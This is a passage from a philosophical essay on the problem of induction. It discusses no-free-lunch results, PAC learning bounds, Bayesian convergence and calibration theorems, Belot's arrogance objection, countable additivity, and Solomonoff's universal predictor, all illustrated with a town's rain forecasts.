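This weaker theorem would not be very worrying if the worlds in which induction fails were rare. The philosopher Roger White argued in 2015 that induction succeeds in far more of the possible sequences of events than it fails in, and that this gives people a reason to trust it before they have any experience of the world.

Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, shows that this is false of any particular method that predicts yes or no. The oatmeal count works for sequences of any length. Ten days allow 1,024 possible sequences, and every such method makes at least eight correct predictions in exactly 56 of them and at most two in another 56. This holds for a method that predicts whatever has been more common so far and for one that predicts the reverse.

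White allowed an inductive method to make no prediction when it finds no pattern. Schurz gives a missing prediction a score of 0.5, the same as a random guess. Methods can then differ in how often they do very well or very badly. For example, a method that never makes a prediction scores exactly 0.5 in all 1,024 sequences. But every method still averages 0.5 over all the sequences, so any method that does very well in some sequences must do badly in others.

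White could reply that he was defending induction in general, not one mechanical method. If dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, a method that predicts the more common kind of day may be wrong every time, but a sensible person would notice the alternation. Schurz answers that "induction in general" does not make definite predictions. On the alternating sequence, a method that looks for repeating pairs of days is right every day, but so is the counter-inductive method that predicts the less common kind of day. Anyone who combines several inductive methods has to decide which one to follow when they disagree, and the combination is then another method with the same average score as the rest.

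Schurz could not refute one version of White's thesis, which concerns a whole family of inductive methods. On this version, the sequences on which at least one of these methods succeeds outnumber those on which at least one of the corresponding counter-inductive methods succeeds. Schurz suspects that this is false too, but says it would be of little use even if true, because no single method succeeds on every sequence where some inductive method does.

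The dispute also depends on what we treat as equally probable. If all sequences of ten days are equally probable, ten wet days in a row have a probability of 1/1,024. If we instead spread belief evenly over the possible chances of rain, as Laplace did, ten wet days have a probability of 1/11, while any particular sequence with five wet days has a probability of only 1/2,772. Orderly worlds then get most of the weight, so induction looks likely to succeed. Schurz sees no objective way to decide which of the two even distributions is more natural. Giving every sequence equal probability is less neutral than it may sound, because over an endless sequence it amounts to certainty that half the days will be wet and that no computable pattern will ever fit them.

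### Justification relative to a stated model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think that a learning algorithm needs a general assumption about the universe. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that the user must supply. A Bayesian program, for example, needs a prior over some set of hypotheses. *Empirical risk minimisation* needs a list of candidate rules, and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The model makes the inductive assumption explicit, and we can ask how well the algorithm does under it.

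Suppose the town's weather station takes 20 yes-or-no readings every evening, such as whether the pressure is falling. Each candidate rule predicts rain tomorrow if and only if every reading in a certain set is a yes. There are 2²⁰ such sets, and so about a million rules. One method picks the rule that made the fewest mistakes on past evenings. If there are H rules, and n examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected error of the chosen rule is at most √(ln H / 2n) above that of the best rule on the list. With 2,773 evenings, that is 5 percentage points. A perverse method picks the rule with the most mistakes, and its expected error is at most 5 points below that of the worst rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say it would be an aberration to call these two methods equally justified, and they cannot imagine a similar guarantee in favour of the perverse one.

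This guarantee holds in every world, including the ones in Wolpert's uniform average, and it is consistent with his theorem. Together, the two results imply that, on that average, even the best of the million rules is wrong at least about 45% of the time, so picking the best rule gives little advantage.

The same thing can happen in a more orderly world. Suppose the readings are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, and it rains exactly when an odd number of them are yes. No rule on the town's list does much better than guessing, although a learner with a different list could predict perfectly. The town can't learn from the guarantee whether its list is good. It needs other knowledge about the weather, which rests on earlier inductions with their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and conclude that asking whether a model is justified leads back to the original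 problem of induction.

Their account is also harder to apply to deep neural networks, where the model and the algorithm are not clearly separate. These networks can represent almost any function, so choosing one as a model rules out very little. Many settings of the network's weights fit the training data perfectly, and the usual training procedure tends to find certain kinds, such as those where small changes to the weights barely affect the predictions. The inductive assumption therefore comes from the network and the training procedure together, so it is hard to state and even harder to check.

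### How many examples are enough

For a list of rules like the town's, we can work out how much data the learner needs. Leslie Valiant began the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning in 1984. In its simplest form, it assumes that one of the H rules on the list is exactly right. The user chooses an error rate e and a probability of failure d that they are willing to accept. If the number of examples m satisfies

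m ≥ (1/e)(ln H + ln(1/d)),

then, with probability at least 1 − d, every rule that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction e of future cases.

For the town's 2²⁰ rules, with e = 0.05 and d = 0.01, ln H is about 13.86 and ln(1/d) is about 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.05 is a little over 369, so 370 evenings are enough. This is because a rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time has less than a 0.95 chance of fitting any one evening, and so less than a 0.95³⁷⁰ chance of fitting all 370, which is about 6 in a billion. With about a million rules, the chance that any such rule fits all 370 evenings is at most about 0.6%.

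Because the bound depends on the logarithm of H, a much longer list needs only a little more data. With 2⁴⁰ rules, the town would need 647 evenings. But the list does have to leave some rules out. The 20 readings allow 2²⁰ different kinds of evening, and if the town considers every possible way of assigning rain to them, there are 2 to the power of 2²⁰ rules. The formula then calls for about 14.5 million evenings, nearly 14 times the number of kinds. This is the no-free-lunch problem again, because when the list includes every possible rule, the town can learn nothing from the evenings it has seen about the kinds it hasn't.

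An infinite list of rules can still be learnable if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that predict rain whenever the air pressure lies between two values have a VC dimension of 2. They can label any two different pressures in all four ways, but no such rule can predict rain at a low pressure and a high one without also predicting it at every pressure in between. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough for every distribution.

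All these bounds assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Goodman's riddle shows why that assumption matters. Suppose every rule on the town's list is given a twin that makes the same predictions before 2030 and the opposite ones from 2030 on. This doubles the list but raises the number of evenings needed only from 370 to 384. If all those evenings are from before 2030, however, each rule and its twin fit them equally well. The bound applies to both, because it covers only new evenings from the same distribution, which contains none after 2029. Even with data from another million evenings before 2030, the town would not know which of the two to use from then on.

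## Why a coherent reasoner must expect to be right

Two coherent reasoners can disagree about tomorrow even though neither has made a mistake. Yet if their beliefs satisfy one further axiom, both must be certain that enough data will lead them to the truth. Probability theorists have proved several versions of this result, and many Bayesians have used them to answer the complaint that subjective priors make science a matter of opinion. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that the results count against the Bayesian account of rationality, because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

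### Doob's theorem

The further axiom is *countable additivity*. The ordinary laws of probability imply that when finitely many events exclude one another, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this to an endless list of events. For example, the town's first dry day could come on day 1, day 2 and so on without end, and under the axiom the probability that a dry day ever comes is the sum of the probabilities of these dates. A reasoner whose beliefs obey only the finite version can give each date a probability of zero and still be certain that a dry day will come. Philosophers call such beliefs *merely finitely additive*.

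Joseph Doob's theorem, in the version that Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, set out, covers any hypothesis H whose truth depends only on the complete, endless record of wet and dry days. One such hypothesis is that the rain will some day stop for good. Write hₙ for the record of the first n days, and let P be a countably additive prior. Then P gives probability 1 to the set of weather sequences on which

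P(H | hₙ) tends to 1 if H is true, and to 0 if H is false.

Before seeing any data, the reasoner is certain that their belief about H will converge to the truth. The theorem does not apply if even the endless record would not settle whether H is true. In Belot's example, someone hears the results of a coin's tosses and has to work out both its bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

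A simple case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/2 to rain every day forever, 1/4 to rain on day 1 only, 1/8 to rain on days 1 and 2 only, and so on. After n wet days, the rivals to endless rain that are still possible had a total prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The probability of endless rain is therefore (1/2)/(1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ), which is about 0.998 after ten wet days and tends to 1. Pomatto and Sandroni (2017) point out in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference* that this result relies on countable additivity. If the probabilities of the rivals add up to 1/2, the total for those that survive n days must tend to zero as n grows.

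Now suppose the reasoner's probabilities are only finitely additive. The reasoner can then give probability 1/2 to the rain stopping some day, but zero to its stopping on any particular day. Each wet day rules out only an event of probability zero, so the probability of endless rain stays at 1/2 however many wet days go by.

### Whose probability it is

The "probability 1" in Doob's theorem is the reasoner's own probability. The dogmatist in the section on Hume, who is sure that the chance of rain is above 1/2 when it is 1/4, therefore satisfies the theorem. Skyrms made the same point in defence of the Bayesian. In a passage quoted in Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* (2024), he argues that it makes no sense for a reasoner to ask why the real situation should not belong to the set with probability zero, because "You do believe that the real situation is not in that set". Zaffora Blando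 concludes that the theorem does not establish the reliability of Bayesian learning from a third-person standpoint. It does show that a coherent reasoner who accepts the axiom cannot be a sceptic about learning from experience.

Stronger guarantees exist for some problems. The mildest of Skyrms's sceptics, who gives some probability to every interval of possible chances of rain, will find the true chance with probability 1 according to that chance, not just according to the sceptic. But Belot describes results by the statistician David Freedman that show how easily such guarantees fail. Suppose the town records the number of lightning strikes each day, which could be any whole number. A prior can then give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and still lead a reasoner to near certainty about a particular false hypothesis, on practically any data that the truth would produce.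 Other priors for the same problem succeed whatever the truth is. Both kinds of reasoner are equally certain of success, so the town can't use a reasoner's confidence to work out which kind it has.

### How reasoners come to agree

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a companion theorem about two reasoners. Let P and Q be the reasoners' probability functions, both countably additive, and suppose that P gives positive probability to every event to which Q does. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the largest difference between P(A | hₙ) and Q(A | hₙ) over all events A tends to zero as n grows. If Q also gives positive probability to every event to which P does, both reasoners are certain that their forecasts of all future events will converge.

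Q can also be the process that actually produces the weather. Pomatto and Sandroni describe the case in which P spreads its prior over a countable list of processes, giving each a positive probability. Whichever of them is at work, P's forecasts will eventually be indistinguishable from those of someone who knew the process. This is close to what the town wants, but it holds only if the true process is on the list.

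The condition is also stronger than it looks. Laplace's rain forecaster spreads belief evenly over every possible chance of rain, so it gives probability zero to the proportion of wet days tending to exactly 0.9. Someone who is certain that the chance of rain is exactly 0.9 is sure of this outcome. The two will always disagree about this limit, even if 90% of days are wet and their forecasts for tomorrow grow closer.

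Forecasters can also agree and still be wrong. The rain forecaster and the desert program from the first section do satisfy the condition, so each must expect that they will eventually agree. If wet and dry days alternate, both will end up forecasting about a 1/2 chance of rain every day and miss the pattern.

### Dawid's theorem on calibration

Dawid proved a similar result about calibration. His forecaster gives a probability each evening for some event on the following day, using everything that has happened so far, including how earlier forecasts turned out. As in the stricter test from the first section, a tester chooses which days to check without seeing their outcomes, but may use anything known on the evening before. Let pₖ be the proportion of checked days up to day k on which the event occurred, and fₖ the average forecast for those days. The theorem is that if the tester checks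 infinitely many days, the forecaster must give probability 1 to

pₖ − fₖ → 0.

The tester may check only the days with forecasts close to some value, such as 30%, so the forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The forecaster must also be certain of passing every other test that follows the rules.

The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. In the forecaster's own view, each day's error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast) has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened before. Dawid divides the error on the first checked day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3, and so on, and adds the results. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, so the variance of the total never exceeds 0.42. Winnings in a fair game with bounded variance converge to a limit with probability 1, and when this total converges, the average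 error must go to zero.

In Dawid's example, a forecaster states a median every evening for the next day's maximum temperature, a value he thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or not. He gives a higher temperature a probability of 1/2 each day, whatever the record, so in his view the successive results are like tosses of a fair coin. Now suppose that 80 of the first 100 temperatures exceed his medians. By his own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was about 6 in 10 billion. Yet if he is coherent, he must still give a probability of exactly 1/2 to the next temperature's exceeding the next median. He may have learned from his misses and raised his medians, but a number is his median only if he thinks the temperature has a probability of 1/2 of exceeding it.

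Most people in the forecaster's position would recalibrate. Since their medians had been too low four times out of five, they would give a probability of 0.8 to the next temperature exceeding their next median. Several statisticians have proposed procedures for doing this. Dawid objects that the forecaster already knew about the 80 times the temperature had exceeded his median when he stated the new one. He would therefore be giving the same event probabilities of both 0.5 and 0.8 on the same evidence. Someone could buy a ticket from him for $50 that pays $100 if the event happens, then sell it back to him for $80. Planning the adjustment in advance wouldn't help, because his probability would then have been 0.8 all along and the number he announced would never have been his median.

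The situation is different for someone who states all their medians at once, say for the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and a hundred other quantities. Learning some of the answers gives them new evidence about the rest, so they can coherently revise their remaining forecasts, as long as they thought from the beginning that their errors might be related.

### Should anyone be certain of their own calibration?

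Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. He endorses a version of what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which is to give a positive probability to anything that might really happen. A dart landing on one exact point of the board can have probability zero, since nobody needs to worry about it. But real forecasters are often poorly calibrated, and a coherent forecaster has to give probability zero to being poorly calibrated in the long run. Dawid thinks forecasters should treat their probabilities as tentatively as they would a piece of statistical software, and change them if they are clearly out of line with events. He admits that doing this is incoherent and doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

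In his printed reply, Kadane said he did not find the theorem unreasonable. It concerns an infinite future, so no finite run of misses contradicts it. He also pointed out that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has decided in advance how to respond to every possible record, even those that include scientific discoveries nobody has made yet. A person who had really done this would have no reason to change that response when one of those records arrived.

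Kadane's reply works for an ideal reasoner, but it also makes Dawid's advice look sensible for everyone else, because no human has thought through every possible record. The rain forecaster is a program whose formula does fix a response to every record, but its makers never considered most of those records. If the formula had given extremely low probabilities to 80 of the first 100 results, the makers would have good reason to suspect the model, even though the program has no way to do so.

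Dawid also describes a case in which the forecaster's certainty is well founded. If some process in the model generates the data and the prior covers the whole model, then under mild conditions the forecasts approach the true probabilities and are in fact calibrated. He notes that a failure of calibration therefore discredits the entire model.

### No forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

In 1985 David Oakes proved that every forecasting system, coherent or not, is badly calibrated on some sequence of events. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), presents the argument as a contest against an opponent who controls the weather. The opponent looks at each forecast and makes the next day wet if the probability of rain is below 1/2, and dry otherwise. If the days are grouped by whether the forecast was below 1/2, at least one group is infinite, and the forecasts in that group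 are wrong by an average of at least 1/2.

Laplace's rule is easy to defeat in this way. It starts at 1/2, so the opponent makes day 1 dry. The forecast then drops to 1/3, so day 2 is wet, which returns the forecast to 1/2 and makes day 3 dry. The dry and wet days continue to alternate. Taken together, the forecasts look fine, as they did in the first section, but it stays dry on every day with a forecast of exactly 1/2 and rains on every day with a lower one.

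Mark Schervish strengthened the result by showing that some sequences defeat every computable forecasting system at once. These results are consistent with Dawid's theorem, because a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to all the sequences on which they would fail. The weather only has to happen to follow such a sequence for the forecaster to fail, even if no opponent can predict the forecaster's thoughts. However, forecasters who can randomise do better in some versions of the contest.

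### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot's argument against the Bayesian account of rationality, with countable additivity included, has these premises:

1. Some questions about an endless sequence stay open however much of it anyone has seen.
2. On such a question, every prior fails to reach the truth on infinitely many sequences. For an open-minded prior, the sequences on which it fails are *typical*, in a sense borrowed from topology.
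3. A Bayesian must nevertheless give probability zero to failing.
4. A reasonable person could think that there is some chance of failing at so hard a task.

He concludes that Bayesianism forbids a reasonable kind of modesty.

No one can tell from a finite record whether the rain will some day stop for good, because any record could continue with endless dry days or with rain every other week. Belot calls a prior *open-minded* about such a question if, after any record, some continuations would bring the probability of "yes" to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2. For him, the prior succeeds if this probability eventually stays on the correct side of 1/2, which is a weaker result than Doob's theorem guarantees.

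One open-minded prior of the kind he has in mind gives probability 1/2 to the weather following tosses of a fair coin forever. The other half goes to the weather following a fair coin through some day and being dry after that. This half is divided among the possible days in the proportions 1/2 for no rain at all, 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2, and so on. By Bayes's rule, the reasoner thinks the rain will probably stop for good, if it has not already, whenever the current dry spell has lasted longer than the whole record before it.

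An opponent can now keep this reasoner changing their mind for ever. It rains on day 1 and stays dry on days 2 and 3, which brings the reasoner's probability that the rain will stop for good to 0.58. The opponent then makes it rain on day 4, and the probability falls to 0.06. After five dry days it is back to 0.57, so the opponent makes it rain on day 10, and the probability falls to 0.001. If the opponent continues in this way, with rain on days 22, 46, 94 and so on, the rain never stops for good, but the reasoner repeatedly concludes that it probably will. Belot shows that the same strategy works against any open-minded prior.

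A prior that is not open-minded fails differently. After some finite record, it settles permanently on one answer although both are still possible, so it is wrong on every continuation where the other answer is true. No prior can avoid both kinds of failure.

The reasoner in the example still gives the opponent's whole strategy probability zero. If the weather follows a fair coin, the chance of 11 dry days after rain on day 10 is 1 in 2,048, and the chance of 23 dry days after rain on day 22 is about 1 in 8 million. These chances shrink so quickly that the reasoner is certain only finitely many such dry spells will occur. Belot accepts that every other method of answering the question also fails on infinitely many sequences, but he objects that only the Bayesian has to be certain of success.

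### What "typical" means here

Topologists can call some sets of sequences large and others small without using probabilities. One way to do this uses a game in which two players write an endless weather record together, taking turns to add as many days as they like. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can keep the resulting record out of it, however the first player plays. A property is *typical* if the sequences that lack it form a negligible set.

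Failure is typical for the reasoner above. On each turn, the second player writes enough dry days to persuade the reasoner that the rain will probably stop, then writes a wet one. Nothing the first player writes can prevent this, so the reasoner always keeps changing their mind over the finished record. In his paper on calibration, Belot uses the same game to show that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on typical sequences. On each turn, the second player copies Oakes's opponent for long enough to make the forecasts miscalibrated.

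One reply is that typicality in this sense has little to do with what anyone should expect. Zaffora Blando quotes Simon Huttegger, who argues that topology is a theory of closeness and limits, that probability is a theory of rational belief, and that no general principle connects them in the way Belot needs. Coin tossing supports his argument. Someone who tosses a fair coin for ever should be sure that the proportion of heads will tend to 1/2. But the sequences on which this happens are negligible, because on every turn the second player can write enough heads to push the proportion above 90%. So anyone who expected typical behaviour from a fair coin would expect the proportion of heads never to converge.

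Jessi Cisewski and colleagues took the coin example to refute Belot because they read him as forbidding anyone to give probability zero to a typical set. According to Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), he needs only the weaker claim that it is sometimes permissible to give failure a positive probability when failure is typical. This is a fairer reading, and the coin example does not refute it. But Belot still needs a reason to think that topological typicality should affect even which degrees of confidence are permissible. Nielsen and Stewart say they are sympathetic to this objection too.

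Belot considers the reply that open-minded priors are themselves irrational. His counterexample is Hyperion, a moon of Saturn. Suppose someone records, second by second, which of two points on its surface is closer to the planet, and wants to know whether the whole sequence is periodic. They think the motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic in some very complicated way. It seems odd to say that rationality requires them to let some finite stretch of data settle the matter permanently. Belot is right about this, and his argument doesn't need the topology, because the intuition that a person may doubt they will succeed at such a task is at least as plausible as any claim about typical sequences.

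*Pride and Probability* shows which questions give rise to the conflict. Zaffora Blando considers priors that give positive probability to every finite record. If a finite amount of data is bound to settle a question, such as whether it will rain this week, these priors reach the truth on every sequence. They also succeed on typical sequences if finite data could establish one answer but not the other. For example, one dry day would refute "It will rain every day", but no number of wet days would prove it. The conflict first appears at the next level of complexity, which includes questions about what happens eventually and for ever. That level and every higher one contain questions on which success is untypical. Belot's problem is therefore widespread in the mathematics, but it does not affect the forecasts the town needs each evening, because finite data will settle them.

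### Giving up countable additivity

Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 by dropping countable additivity. De Finetti had already given a well-known argument for doing so. He imagined a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, and thought that a rational person could consider it fair. Countable additivity rules this out because the tickets' probabilities must sum to one, and equal probabilities sum to either zero or infinity. A reasoner whose probabilities are only finitely additive can give each ticket zero and still be certain that some ticket will win. Elga constructed a prior of this kind that gives positive probability to failing on a question where failure is typical, so coherence in this weaker sense permits modesty.

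Nielsen and Stewart extended the result by showing that for any countably additive prior, there is a merely finitely additive one that gives the same probability to every finite record but probability 1 to every typical set. The two reasoners would make identical forecasts over any finite period and differ only on questions about the endless future. Choosing the modest one would therefore not improve the town's forecast on any evening.

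Gong and colleagues object that this is not modesty in any ordinary sense. They call a belief *deceptive* if it converges to certainty in a falsehood. For example, suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the weather follows a fair coin, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it rains every day until a date picked by de Finetti's lottery, after which each day has a 0.9 chance of rain. On the second hypothesis, the probability of a dry day by any particular date is zero, because every finite set of tickets has probability zero. The first dry day therefore makes the reasoner certain that the weather follows a fair coin. If the second hypothesis is true, a dry day is still bound to come eventually, and the reasoner will then stay certain of the coin forever, even as the proportion of wet days approaches 0.9.

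This reasoner admits at the outset that there is a 50% chance of ending up certain of something false. The admission does not affect what they do later, because after the first dry day they act exactly as if they had found the truth. Gong and colleagues are right that this is a poor sort of humility. Their objection shows that giving up countable additivity can have serious drawbacks, but it does not restore the case for making the axiom compulsory, because it does not show that those who keep it have any assurance from outside their own beliefs.

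### What the axiom rules out

Pomatto and Sandroni worked out exactly which doubts about induction countable additivity excludes. Their reasoner has a countable list of *laws*, which are complete sequences that follow some pattern, such as all the sequences that a computer program could generate. The reasoner gives every law a positive probability, and also gives a positive probability to there being no law at all. Two kinds of doubt are then possible, which they name after Hume and Goodman without claiming to represent either philosopher fully:

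- A *Humean* sceptic may watch data follow a law for ever without becoming nearly certain that there is any law.
- A *Goodmanian* sceptic may take it for granted that there is a law, but never become nearly certain which one it is.

A reasoner whose probabilities are only finitely additive can have either doubt without the other. The reasoner who gave probability 1/2 to endless rain, and zero to its stopping on any particular day, had the Goodmanian doubt, because both possibilities are laws and the probability of endless rain never changed. A reasoner can have the Humean doubt by dividing belief equally between a countably additive prior over the laws and a second prior that gives every finite record the same probability as the first does, but is certain that there is no law. No finite record can then move the probability that there is a law from 1/2.

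The main theorem is that a coherent reasoner is free of both doubts if and only if their beliefs are countably additive, at least over the events that the two doubts concern. The finite laws of probability thus permit scepticism about universal laws, but a person who adopts countable additivity as an axiom rules out both doubts before seeing any data. The betting argument for coherence uses only finite sets of bets, so it does not settle whether to accept the axiom. Some philosophers extend that argument to infinite sets, and others defend the axiom because so much mathematics depends on it. De Finetti rejected it as a general requirement of rationality.

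Pomatto and Sandroni also prove that every coherent reasoner, countably additive or not, must come to trust a law over any fixed number of future days if the data keep following it. The probability of rain on all of the first n days falls as n grows, but it can never fall below the probability of endless rain. If the probability of endless rain is positive, the falling probability must level off, so the probability of rain on all of the next thousand days, given rain on every day so far, tends to 1. Even the Goodmanian sceptic, whose probability of endless rain stayed at 1/2, is certain of rain on each of the next thousand days.

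This result depends on the prior, and it gives no date by which the forecasts must become accurate. If a reasoner gives endless rain a prior probability of 0.01, they can give rain a probability below 0.9 on at most 43 days of an unbroken wet run, because the product of their daily probabilities for rain cannot fall below 0.01. But those days could come at any time. For example, if the reasoner puts the remaining 0.99 on the hypothesis that it will rain for exactly a million days, then after a million wet days they will give rain a probability of 0.01 for the next day. The result does not apply to a reasoner who finds every sequence equally probable, because that prior gives endless rain a probability of zero.

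## Whether one learning method could work in every computable world

Every learner needs an inductive assumption, but some assumptions rule out much less than others. In 1964 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that assumes only that a computer program could describe the process behind the data. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this predictor solves the problem of inductive reasoning in much the same sense that classical logic solves that of deductive reasoning. Solomonoff's predictor is probably the strongest candidate for a *universal predictor*, a single method that succeeds on every pattern any computable method could learn.

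### Mixing hypotheses

Write a weather record as a string of 1s for wet days and 0s for dry ones. A hypothesis gives every possible record a probability. Suppose there is a numbered list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂ and so on, with positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to at most 1. The *Bayesian mixture* of these hypotheses gives the record x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

Its forecast of rain after x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the record x followed by a wet day. This is Bayes's rule with the weights as the prior.

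If it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one, Laplace's rule never learns the pattern. A mixture could give Laplace's rule a weight of 0.99 and the hypothesis that rain alternates in this way a weight of 0.01. Laplace's rule gives the first ten days a probability of 1/2,772, while the alternating hypothesis gives them a probability of 1. The ten days therefore raise the probability of the alternating hypothesis from 1% to about 97%, and the mixture forecasts rain on day 11 with a probability of 0.98.

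This works because ξ(x) is never less than wμ(x), the true hypothesis's own share of the sum. If the true hypothesis predicts every day with certainty, μ(x) stays at 1, so the mixture always gives the actual record a probability of at least w. Each day's shortfall is 1 minus the probability that the mixture gave to that day's actual weather. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the shortfalls over an endless future add up to at most ln(1/w), which is about 4.6 when w is 0.01. Because this total is finite, the shortfalls must tend to zero. If the true process involves chance, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

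### Putting every computable process on the list

A process is *computable* if a program can calculate, to any desired precision, the probability it gives to any record. Every program is a finite text, so we can in principle number all the programs, and with them all the computable processes. Solomonoff proposed a mixture of all these processes, in which each extra bit in a process's shortest program halves its weight. If the shortest program for a deterministic pattern is K bits long, the predictor's total shortfall on that pattern is at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

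The list includes Laplace's rule, alternation and patterns that no person would spot, such as every 74th binary digit of π. Rathmanner and Hutter also consider a complicated image of a million bits that repeats for ever. The bound starts at about 693,000 but becomes very small after one complete showing, because a short program can then copy the image. The predictor also works for some processes that are not computable. If the chance of rain is a number that no program can calculate, the predictor still does nearly as well as Laplace's rule, because Laplace's rule is a short program.

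Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that assuming the world is computable is still an inductive assumption. Nobody knows whether nature produces only computable processes, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out. He also considers a more modest defence. Any forecasting method that people can build is a program, and the mixture's regret against any particular program, measured by a suitable loss, stays below a fixed limit whatever the weather does. So perhaps the mixture succeeds whenever any method could. But this defence assumes that only programs are possible methods, so the mixture would have to be a program too.

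### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that it cannot be. His target was Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to write down inductive reasoning as a formal logic. Putnam thought such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and should itself be computable. He proved that no method can do both:

1. Take any program that turns a weather record into a probability of rain for the next day.
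2. Run it each evening. If it gives rain a probability of 1/2 or less, make the next day wet. Otherwise make it dry.
3. This recipe only requires running the forecaster and comparing a number with 1/2, so a program can carry it out. The weather it produces is therefore a computable pattern.
4. The forecaster never gives the actual weather a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern.

With Laplace's rule, the forecasts run 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, and the weather goes wet, dry, wet, dry forever, much as it did with Oakes's opponent. This pattern is easy to notice. Putnam's third step is that the opponent can be a program whenever the forecaster is one, so some other program predicts the resulting weather perfectly.

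Adding the missing pattern to the method doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent then produces a different one. For example, the mixture with a 1% weight on alternation gives rain on day 1 a probability of 0.505, so the opponent makes day 1 dry. This refutes the alternating hypothesis, which began with a wet day, and leaves only Laplace's rule. The opponent then produces wet, wet, dry, wet, dry and so on, a pattern the mixture never learns. Adding that pattern too would lead the opponent to produce another.

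Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument no program can compute it. Computing it would require a list of exactly those programs that return a number for every input, and no program can print such a list. Belot gives the standard proof in *Mechanical Turkeys*. Suppose a program could print this list. Someone could then write a new program that takes a number k, runs the kth program on the list with input k, and adds one to the result. The new program always returns a number, but for every k its result on input k differs from the kth program's, so it is missing from the list.

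Belot also asks how much a learner loses by being both computable and Bayesian. If some program can learn to predict every pattern in a given set, then a computable Bayesian can too. But such a learner cannot in general become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it has, and it cannot always use a prior that includes all the relevant background knowledge. This lack of confidence could be expensive for the town, which puts up its flood barrier when the forecast reaches 0.2. A forecast of 0.4 on a day that turns out dry correctly favors dry weather, but the town would still put up the barrier.

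### Approximating the forecast

Solomonoff found a possible way around Putnam's argument, and Leonid Levin made this approach rigorous in the early 1970s. They allowed programs that may stop producing output. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the record x when its input is the results of endless coin tosses instead of a program.

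No program can calculate M(x), because there is no general test for whether a program that has printed nothing so far will eventually print something. But a program can approximate M(x) from below by running all possible inputs for longer and longer. Whenever an input of L bits makes the machine print x, the program adds 2⁻ᴸ to its total, unless the input extends one it has already counted. The total never falls and tends to M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is. A quantity that a program can approximate this way is *semi-computable*.

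Some inputs make the machine print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). This means M does not strictly obey the laws of probability. But M is a mixture of all the semi-computable functions of this kind and is itself semi-computable, so this class of functions contains its own mixture. Putnam's argument ruled this out for computable processes.

The town, however, needs a forecast, which is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). As the approximations to both numbers rise, the ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the forecasts are not semi-computable. Suppose they were. A program could then keep writing wet days until its rising approximation to the forecast of rain passed 1/2. This must happen eventually, because endless rain is a computable pattern and the predictor learns all of those. The true forecast would also be above 1/2, since the approximation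 never exceeds it. The program then writes one dry day and repeats the process forever. The resulting weather is computable, but the predictor gives rain a probability above 1/2 before every one of the infinitely many dry days. So it fails to learn a computable pattern, which contradicts the assumption that it learns them all.

A program can still produce a series of estimates that converges on the right forecast, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, which is a problem for a town that has to decide tonight. If a program determines when to stop revising the estimate, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can determine that, the town can't carry out the method. Sterkenburg also shows that it doesn't help to allow every predictor that a program can approximate in this looser sense, because a version of Putnam's argument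 applies to that class too.

Defenders could say that Solomonoff's predictor comes as close as possible to meeting both of Putnam's conditions. Sterkenburg replies that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts, and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He had already reached this conclusion in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). I think he is right if a method has to be something people could use. This leaves open whether the predictor is still useful as an ideal.

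### The choice of programming language

Solomonoff's weights seem to answer Goodman. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints wet days forever is shorter than one that prints 100 wet days and then dry ones, because the second program has to specify the number 100. Steady rain therefore gets more weight than the "wry" pattern. This has an odd side effect, which Rathmanner and Hutter accept. The predictor gives a dry day a higher probability after a million wet days than after 982,093, because a million is easier to specify, though both probabilities are tiny.

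Goodman's reply about words also works for programming languages. If a language has a basic instruction for printing wry days, the wry pattern has the shorter program in that language. The usual answer is the *invariance theorem*, by which changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because a program written in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it. Suppose a pattern takes 20 bits in one language, and a second language needs a 1,000-bit translator to run the same program. The bound on the total shortfall is then about 14 in the first language and about 707 in the second. Both bounds are finite, so a predictor using either language learns the pattern.

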